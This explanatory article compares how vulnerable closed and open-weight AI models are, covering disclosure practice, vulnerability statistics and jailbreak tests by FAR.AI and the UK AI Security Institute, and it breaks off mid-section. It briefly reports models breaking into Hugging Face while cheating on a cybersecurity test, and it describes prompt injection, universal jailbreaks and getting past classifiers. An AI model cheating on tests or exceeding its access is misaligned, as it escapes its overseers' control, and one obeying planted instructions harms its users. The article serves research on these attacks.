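# Are closed AI models less vulnerable than open ones, or are their flaws found later?

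## What counts as a flaw in an AI system, and what is open or closed?

A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Claude is a closed model because its developer, Anthropic, keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use Claude through an app or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, meaning that their developers publish the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

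It is not obvious whether open or closed models are safer. Attackers cannot inspect the internals of a model they cannot download, so closed models may well have fewer exploitable flaws. But researchers cannot inspect those internals either, so perhaps the flaws are still there and the public learns of them later.

### Flaws, and where they sit

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, whether or not that policy is written down. For AI systems, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to safety as well as security and uses the term "flaw", even if nobody meant harm and none has happened. It uses "incident" for cases where harm has occurred. Here, "flaw" and "vulnerability" both mean a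 weakness that lets someone make an AI system break a security or safety property it was meant to keep.

Under that definition, whether a behavior counts as a flaw depends on what the developer promised. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons and an odd phrasing gets an answer anyway, the chatbot has a flaw. A raw model that nobody trained to refuse may give the same answer without breaking any promise by its developer. A developer who promises more can therefore have more flaws counted against it, which is one reason to distrust simple tallies.

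An AI product has layers, and the flaws differ from one layer to the next.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring, and rules about who gets access. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others, but a universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, but they don't all calculate it the same way. If a tester makes ten attempts at each harmful request and exactly one succeeds per request, the success rate is 10% when counted by attempts and 100% when counted by requests.

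Models can also leak training data, because neural networks memorise some of it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists attacks that extract this data and attacks that steal a model's parameters. According to NIST, an attacker who can only send queries cannot recover an exact copy of the parameters, though researchers have reconstructed simple networks by measuring the hardware's electromagnetic emissions. Vulnerability to parameter theft is a flaw only in a closed model, since an open model's parameters are already public.

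Some flaws are in the applications that developers build on top of models, such as assistants and agents connected to mailboxes, web browsers and company files. These connections allow prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that the system will read, and the system obeys it as an instruction. For example, a stranger could send a message containing an order to forward last month's invoices, and an assistant that summarises email might forward them. NIST traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The company that built the assistant may not be the one that trained the model, and it could have built the same assistant on an open-weight model or a closed one.

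**Some flaws are in the ordinary software and servers beneath both.** AI systems have the usual problems of software, such as faulty third-party libraries. The research group Epoch AI (2026) describes a case from July 2026. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models got in by combining at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, which were in the two companies' conventional computer systems rather than in the AI models.

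Keeping the weights private directly affects the model layer. It does not help secure an email assistant that can forward invoices without the user's approval, or a server running an unpatched library.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" and "closed" each cover several levels of access to an AI system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven. The table below follows the report but merges its two most open levels.

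| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| App | Use the model through one interface | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it and change it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
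| Weights, code and data | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience), under a licence that restricts use |

The usual dividing line runs between the fourth and fifth rows. Most of what falls below it is not open source, though people often call it that. Meta, for instance, publishes Llama's weights but not its training code, and attaches a restrictive licence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight if its weights are released, whatever else the developer withholds.

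The line between open and closed models is also not always sharp. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can make it less likely to refuse requests. NIST puts public fine-tuning APIs in the same category as downloadable weights because both let an attacker change the model's parameters. A closed model with a fine-tuning API has some of the same vulnerability as an open one, although its developer can still monitor how customers use it and cut off their access.

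A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

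Someone who uses a closed model is usually using a larger system built around it, which complicates nearly every comparison between open and closed models. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers combine safety training with classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, and with enforcement of their usage policies. Much of this system is hidden, so a user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

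A download of an open model contains little besides the model itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the "system-level protections" of OpenAI's API and products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems. A model's developer can ship a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that access rules cannot apply to weights that everybody already has.

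A company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, behind its own filters. Its customers then have much the same setup as customers of a closed model. So a test that compares a commercial chatbot with a downloaded model with no filters measures the effect of the filters as well as the weights. Such a test is a sensible way to compare what an attacker faces in each case, but it is weak evidence about whether keeping weights secret provides any protection.

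### The dates in a flaw's life

Five dates matter for any flaw: when it entered the system, when someone first found it, when the vendor got a report, when the vendor fixed it, and when the public learned of it.

CERT/CC notes that flaws can enter an AI system at any point from design to deployment. The weakness behind a jailbreak usually comes from training rather than a faulty line of code, so it is already present at release. A prompt injection flaw may enter much later, for example when someone connects the assistant to a mailbox.

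The date of first discovery is the hardest to determine. CERT/CC points out that if one person can find a vulnerability, someone else can too. A criminal who finds it first has no reason to tell anyone. Researchers can measure the disclosure lag, the time from the first *known* discovery to publication, but the true interval may be longer.

When the developer of a closed model fixes a flaw in the version on its servers, every user has the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but, as Tse and colleagues stress, it helps only those who choose to adopt it, and the old copies keep working. The fix becomes available on one date, but users install it at different times or never.

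The dates need not come in order, either. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks turn up on social media, in which case the public may know before the vendor does. Security researchers have built several institutions to prevent that:

- **Coordinated disclosure** means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Its purpose, for CERT/CC, is to reduce the attackers' advantage while the vendor works on the problem.
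- **A vulnerability disclosure policy** is a vendor's published set of rules on what outsiders may report, how they should do it, and what legal protection they get.
- **A bug bounty** is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws.
- **A CVE** (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. As NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains, the MITRE corporation has maintained the catalogue since 1999 with US government sponsorship, and authorised organisations, including software vendors, assign many of the numbers.

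The CVE Program's *About CVE* describes the program's mission as cataloguing "publicly disclosed" vulnerabilities. The catalogue therefore excludes, by design, flaws that someone has found but not made public. This exclusion is separate from any gaps in its coverage of AI.

### Why few known flaws need not mean few flaws

The number of flaws in an AI system can be very different from the number someone has found, and both can be very different from the number the public knows about.

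Suppose a company launches a chat assistant in January with 40 flaws. By March a group of criminals has found three and told nobody. In April the company's testers find six others, fix five and announce nothing. In June an outside researcher reports two flaws, one the criminals had already found and one nobody had found before. The company fixes both in July, and in September the researcher publishes the one the criminals had found. In October the company uses AI tools to find 15 more flaws in its product, fixes them all and publishes the full list.

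| End of | Flaws still in the product | Flaws anyone has found so far | Flaws the public knows of |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| March | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| April | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| July | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| September | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| October | 18 | 25 | 16 |

The public record shows no flaws until September, so the product looks perfect. In October the published count jumps from 1 to 16, and the product looks very insecure in the same month that the company removed almost half of its remaining flaws. The disclosure lag is also misleading, because the researcher's dates suggest that the published flaw was hidden for three months, although criminals had it for at least six.

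A real company could not fill in the second column, because nobody knows how many flaws remain unfound. It is also unclear how to count jailbreaks, since fifty rewordings of one trick might be one flaw or fifty.

Something similar happened to Firefox, the open-source web browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla's engineers shipped about 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, then 423 in April 2026, after they had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other AI models to search the code. Fixes rose because the engineers found more existing flaws, not because the browser had suddenly become less secure. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another 20, in code that anyone could have read the whole time. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423.

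Two vendors with the same flaws and the same diligence could also publish very different totals, because vendors record flaws differently. Mozilla published 316 of the bugs fixed in one Firefox release under three CVE identifiers, and its engineers say that some browser makers create no identifiers for bugs they find themselves.

Counts in the wider CVE catalogue change for similar reasons. GitHub's security advisory team published 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributes much of the increase to the team giving identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. His data uses the date each entry appeared in the catalogue, which can be long after someone found the flaw.

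The number of known flaws also depends on how well people search. Epoch AI counted around 2,500 serious CVEs from 21 large software organisations in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Its researchers attribute part of the rise to flaws becoming easier to find, and think more people looking may also have contributed. Their count excludes flaws that finders have not yet published. Anthropic says Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI, has found more than 10,000 serious ones.

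## What did research on open and closed software find?

Computer scientists argued about openness long before language models existed, first over ciphers and then over ordinary software. For software, "open" usually refers to the source code, the text that programmers write. Anyone can read the source code of Linux, but Microsoft sells Windows in a form that computers can run and people can barely read, which makes it much harder for outsiders to study.

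### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Armies lose equipment and people talk, so designs tend to leak. An army can replace a leaked key the same day, but replacing the whole design could take years.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't show that open systems are safer, though people sometimes cite it that way. Kerckhoffs advised designers not to rely on a secret design, but they can follow that advice and still keep the design secret as an extra obstacle. The advice also fits ciphers better than most software, because only a cipher's short key has to stay secret. A web browser has no such key, and anyone who finds a mistake in its code may be able to exploit it. The case for publishing the code therefore depends on who is likely to find mistakes first.

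### Anderson's symmetry argument

Open-source advocates say that when more people can read the code, more bugs get found and fixed. Their opponents reply that attackers can read it too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that these two effects cancel out under ideal conditions.

Anderson borrows a model from research on software reliability. Suppose people test a program at random and fix each bug they hit. They soon find the bug that turns up every ten minutes on average, then the one that takes 42 minutes, and the remaining bugs get rarer and rarer. If testing hits a particular bug at rate Eᵢ, the chance that nobody has found it after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Adding up the effect of all the remaining bugs in a large program gives a failure rate of roughly

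E ≈ K/t

Here E is the chance that the next hour of testing reveals a security failure, and K depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing time only halves that chance.

Suppose that working without the source code makes bugs λ times harder to find, which slows attackers down by a factor of λ. If the testers don't have the source code either, their t hours of testing find only as many bugs as t/λ hours would with it, so more bugs remain for attackers to find. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is again K/t.

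For example, say K is 10, λ is 5, and testers have put in 10,000 hours. If the code is open, the failure rate is 10/10,000 per hour, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a flaw. If nobody has the code, the testers' 10,000 hours are only as effective as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker with the code could then find a flaw in 200 hours, but one without it takes five times as long, which is again 1,000 hours.

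The answer changes if only one side has the code:

| Who has the source code | What the testing is worth | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Neither | 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Only testers | 10,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Only attackers | 2,000 hours | 200 hours |

A company has its own source code, so one might object that closed software should get the 5,000 hours. Anderson replies that outsiders soon do most of the testing. Even if λ is 100, fifty employees testing for a year are equivalent to only 5,000 outsiders doing the same, and a popular product might have 20,000 outsiders trying it before release. This reply seems weaker if the company keeps searching its own code intensively after release, or if outside users don't report what they find.

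Anderson thought real systems fell short of the ideal. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, it may be easy to search Linux for places where it would work but much more work to test Windows for it. Vendors also have reasons to withhold bad news. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

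Open code benefits only from the scrutiny it actually gets. Volunteers find testing boring, and Anderson doubted that they would study Linux's smartcard drivers as hard as an enemy government might. In 2014 researchers revealed a serious flaw, known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that much of the internet relies on. Few people had been examining the code, even though it had always been open. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that the project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, while its monthly number of code changes tripled. The paper concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may simply mean that a project puts little effort into finding them.

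Very rare bugs favour attackers whether the code is open or closed. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they have fixed the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that the theorem caused consternation because people took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The theorem applies only under ideal conditions, so if one kind of system is safer, the reason must be some departure from those conditions. Finding out how much those departures matter requires studying real software.

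### What the vulnerability records showed

Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared nine closed and eight open software packages, all widely used and chosen to include packages that did similar jobs, such as Internet Explorer and Firefox. Schryen took the flaws from the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST builds on the CVE catalogue, then checked by hand whether the vendors had issued patches.

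In 12 of the 17 packages, published flaws accumulated at a steady pace, and Schryen found no difference in this pattern between open and closed software. On a ten-point severity scale, the typical score was 5.7 for open packages and 6.8 for closed ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 packages, even a fairly large difference might not have been.

Patching varied more. The median share of published flaws still unpatched was 17.6% for open packages and 30.4% for closed ones. But the closed packages ranged from 4% for Office 2003 to 66% for Internet Explorer 7, both made by Microsoft. Schryen concluded that patching depends mainly on the vendor's policy, although no open package did as badly as the worst closed ones.

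Counting flaws alone can mislead, as the two browsers show. Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 came out in the same week of October 2006. By January 2009 the database listed 167 flaws for Firefox, more than twice the 74 it listed for Internet Explorer. But Microsoft had left more publicly known flaws unpatched than Mozilla had, 49 compared with 34.

Schryen also found signs of delayed publication. The vulnerability database listed no flaws in Oracle's 10g database software for its first 202 days, then ten on a single day in August 2004. Schryen thought it reasonable to assume that someone had found them much earlier. But a long gap doesn't prove that anyone concealed flaws, and it can happen with open software too. Apache 2, an open-source web server, went a year before its first published flaw, possibly because its programmers had rewritten much of the code and attackers' knowledge of the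 old version was little help.

If closed vendors quietly fixed more of the bugs they found themselves, Schryen's data would not show it.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Finding and fixing a flaw makes a program safer only if someone else might otherwise have found and used it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that this may be too unlikely to justify the effort. Publishing a flaw tells every attacker about it, and users are slow to install patches. In Rescorla's analysis, a researcher who discovers a flaw reduces the expected damage by disclosing it only if

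p(C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the probability that an attacker would rediscover the flaw, C_private is the damage a few attackers do while only they know about it, and C_public is the damage done after everyone knows. If C_public is $100,000 and C_private is $25,000, disclosure reduces the expected damage only when p is above 80%.

To estimate that chance, Rescorla checked whether the rate at which people found flaws was falling. If the rate stays the same for years, many flaws must remain, and the chance of someone else finding the same one is small. Rescorla examined two closed operating systems (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open ones (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and found no clear decline in any of them, though the data were too messy to rule out a slow one.

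Two years later, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* did find a decline in reports of old flaws. It studied OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers take security unusually seriously. The developers publish every past change to the code, so the researchers could trace when each flaw was introduced. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the first version studied. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the gaps between reports and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which implies that about 42 remained.

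The decline was slow, however. Although anyone could read the code, half of the old flaws that were eventually found took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so part of the decline could reflect a loss of interest.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox, from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Yet AI models helped Mozilla find hundreds more Firefox bugs in 2026. Perhaps earlier finders were running out of flaws that their methods could detect, while others remained.

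Disclosure could also help by embarrassing vendors into patching faster. Rescorla wrote that there was no good data for this effect. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure does speed up patches. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted their data from 2001 to 2003 and described the curves as going against the popular belief that public pressure works. A raw comparison of patch times is hard to interpret, because researchers may be more willing to publish minor flaws, which vendors would be slow to fix anyway.

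### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla treated flaws as if people found them at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that rediscoveries in OpenBSD were correlated and argued for disclosure.

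Better data came from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report in which Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) covering 2002 to 2016. The exploits targeted vulnerabilities that had no public fix when their finders discovered them. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the underlying flaw became public, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. None of the characteristics Ablon and Bogart examined, including whether the source code was open or closed, predicted whether a flaw would have a long or short life.

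These numbers may not apply widely. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection is small and perhaps unrepresentative. It also notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiling worry about rival spy agencies finding them in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said the average shelf life was closer to one year.

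Herr, Ablon and colleagues (2017) discussed the issue at the Black Hat security conference in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris had studied a larger set of more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that two or more parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. The gap between that estimate and RAND's is not very surprising, since the two groups studied different kinds of flaws and different finders.

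Rediscovery may be more common now that many people search with similar AI tools. According to a 2026 statement quoted on Hacker News, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified the vulnerable code behind four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. That is only six flaws in one program, but four of six is far higher than 5.7%.

Researchers can also use the overlap between two finders to estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program and another team, working independently, finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found 40% of the second team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 100 in total. The two teams have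 found 58 of them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves 42.

The method works only if every flaw is about equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Imagine a program with 20 easy flaws that every team finds and 200 hard ones, of which each team finds 20. Two teams would have 40 flaws each and would probably share about 22, so the formula would give a total of 73 instead of 220. If the teams search different parts of the program, the estimate will be too high.

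The low rediscovery rate that RAND found makes it less risky to keep a flaw secret, but it also suggests that many flaws are left to find. If outsiders find only 5.7% of a secret stockpile in a year, they are probably finding only a small share of all comparable flaws.

A company with a closed product could do this calculation by comparing its own testers' findings with the reports it gets from outside, but outsiders usually can't because they don't have the company's list of known flaws.

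### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The software debate is about who gets to read the code, and nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. If a programmer forgets to check a password, a reviewer can point to the line where the check should be, but there is no such line in a model that obeys an instruction planted in an email. Attackers and defenders can both make use of weights, but publishing them doesn't open them to the kind of review that source code gets, and we can infer little about the λ for weights from Anderson's λ for source code.

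For some attacks, λ may be close to 1. Someone looking for a jailbreak by trial and error only has to send text to the model and read the replies, and a closed model's customers can do that as easily as someone who has downloaded an open one. Keeping the weights secret does little to slow this kind of search, although the company running the model can notice suspicious requests and close the account.

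Anderson also assumed that each bug disappears once someone finds it and that fixing it introduces no new ones. Software patches don't always fit these assumptions, and AI models seem to fit them even less. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave a reworded version working, and it may change how the model answers unrelated questions.

Rescorla's calculation also changes for AI models. Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software does harm largely because users are slow to patch. Users of a closed model have no patch to install, so publishing a flaw after the company has fixed it should do little damage unless the same trick works on other models. Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model also helps people attack old copies. By this reasoning, the case for publishing fixed flaws is stronger for closed models than for open ones.

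But closed models are also the easiest to fix without telling anyone. Rescorla noted that a vendor of closed software might avoid the drawbacks of disclosure by including security fixes in routine updates without announcing them, although attackers were rumoured to examine those updates for changes. When a company changes a model on its own servers, it doesn't send out an update for attackers to examine. Unless the company keeps the old version available, outsiders may have no way to confirm that the flaw existed.

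## Under the same attacks, do closed models hold up better?

Customers can try jailbreaks on closed models too, so any greater resistance probably comes from the filters and monitoring the company runs around the model, or from the effort it put into refusal training. Several groups attacked leading models in 2025 and 2026. Some closed models resisted the attacks very well, but others were about as easy to break as open-weight ones.

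### FAR.AI's test of four closed models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. All four are closed, so the test shows how much closed models differ from each other but can't compare them with open ones.

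The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose the combinations at random for 1,000 of these, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of these domains.

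Trying every attack on every request for all four models would have taken more than two million attempts. The researchers instead tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. They tested these on 24 more requests, then ran only the attacks that passed both rounds on the full set. This probably missed few real jailbreaks, because an attack that works three times in four has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

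| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made attacks on the two weaker models far more successful. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did might do better. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find the building blocks of some of the expert's attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

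The $58 figure is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and would want it to work reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of screening candidates cheaply, checking the promising ones on about a hundred requests, and stopping at the first success. Outside biology, that costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

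The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, since nobody found a jailbreak at that price. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share that work is probably below about 0.3%, because a higher share would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. An attacker drawing from the same pool should therefore expect to try more than 300 candidates, and the researchers based the figure on the cost of doing so. They give the same lower bound, $14,200, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. The true cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 this way could be $15,000 or $15 million, and the estimate doesn't cover attacks outside the pool.

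FAR.AI used an AI model to judge which attacks had worked, and its errors could affect the counts. The team's experts read 600 responses and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the 75% cutoff. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so if the errors were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%. They can't have been spread quite evenly, because ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, this test alone doesn't show that Grok 4.5 is safe in biology.

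Judging errors are a less likely explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's zeros. The team also read 200 randomly chosen responses from those companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed cases.

Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biology attacks that had broken Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains.

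### Why other testers broke GPT-5.6 Sol within hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got a very different result for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that best resisted FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. FAR.AI tested the model the following week and found none. Some of AISI's jailbreaks got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

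Both results can be right, because the two groups attacked in different ways. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and excluded any method that adapts to the target's responses. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, and they had help that ordinary attackers don't get. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, gave them the exact wording of its policy, and showed them in real time how its classifiers labelled each message. A tester with that information can see which safeguard blocked an attempt and work on getting past it.

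Timing may also have mattered. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, so FAR.AI was probably attacking a better-defended system than AISI had. But AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 produced no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts found one for cyberattacks in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

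Attackers can also automate how they adjust an attack. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left out this and similar methods because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

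So FAR.AI's zeros are good evidence that someone combining well-known tricks will struggle to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are not much evidence about a skilled and patient attacker. AISI's results show that such an attacker can succeed with inside information. An outsider would probably take longer, because they would have to guess which safeguard caused each refusal, and OpenAI might suspend their account before they succeeded.

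### Tests that include open-weight models

AISI roughly measures how well a model resists attack by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. When AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, the experts had found one in every system they had tested. They broke open-weight models much more quickly than well-defended closed models, but about as quickly as closed models from developers with weaker defences.

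In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said that defenders had made much less progress against attackers who can manipulate a model's weights directly. A summary published with the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise. Davies didn't give that figure in the talk, and the summary doesn't name the models compared, so it is best taken as a rough indication.

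In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

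This large gap may not show an advantage for closed models, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. If the range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, as TechRepublic's account implies, then an open-weight model did about as well as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. The gap would then have more to do with how the developers trained their models than with whether they published the weights.

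TechRepublic also says that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights instead of through the companies' APIs. CAISI presumably did this only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of the others. CAISI's tests of GPT-5 and Opus 4 may therefore have included some of the companies' filters.

CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to prompt injection than leading American ones.

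A later DeepSeek model was no harder to jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI and found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked without changes. It also worked through an API, where the company running the model could have added filters, so publishing the weights doesn't explain that failure.

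FAR.AI used this weakness when it built its leaderboard. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests and the sample answers for judging responses. They also had open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models often refused to.

Open-weight models also differ from each other in how well they resist attacks. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco tested several of them, including with attacks spread over multiple messages. Google's Gemma held up comparatively well, which Cisco links to Google's emphasis on safety. Cisco advises organisations to check, before adopting a model, whether its lab prioritised safety or capability.

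### Results that favour open models, or neither side

Closed models had no systematic advantage over open ones in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti et al., 2025), which tested both kinds with harmful requests rewritten as poems. Poetry is only one kind of attack, but it is a useful check because developers are less likely to have prepared for it than for well-known jailbreaks. Closed models may do better in other tests partly because their developers have already blocked the attacks that testers use.

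On aiXamine, a platform for testing the safety and security of language models, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 has a higher overall score than every model it tests through an API. But aiXamine also tests for problems such as unfairness, made-up facts and needless refusals, so a high overall score doesn't show that Qwen3.5 is the hardest model to jailbreak.

Both tests also leave out retraining. They send text to a model and examine its answers, which is all a closed model's customer can do. Someone who downloads Qwen3.5 can also retrain it to stop refusing. The tests fairly compare how the models respond to the same text, but they underestimate what an attacker can do to an open one.

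### How much do the filters contribute?

The best test of what filters add is to run the same attack on the same model with and without them. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

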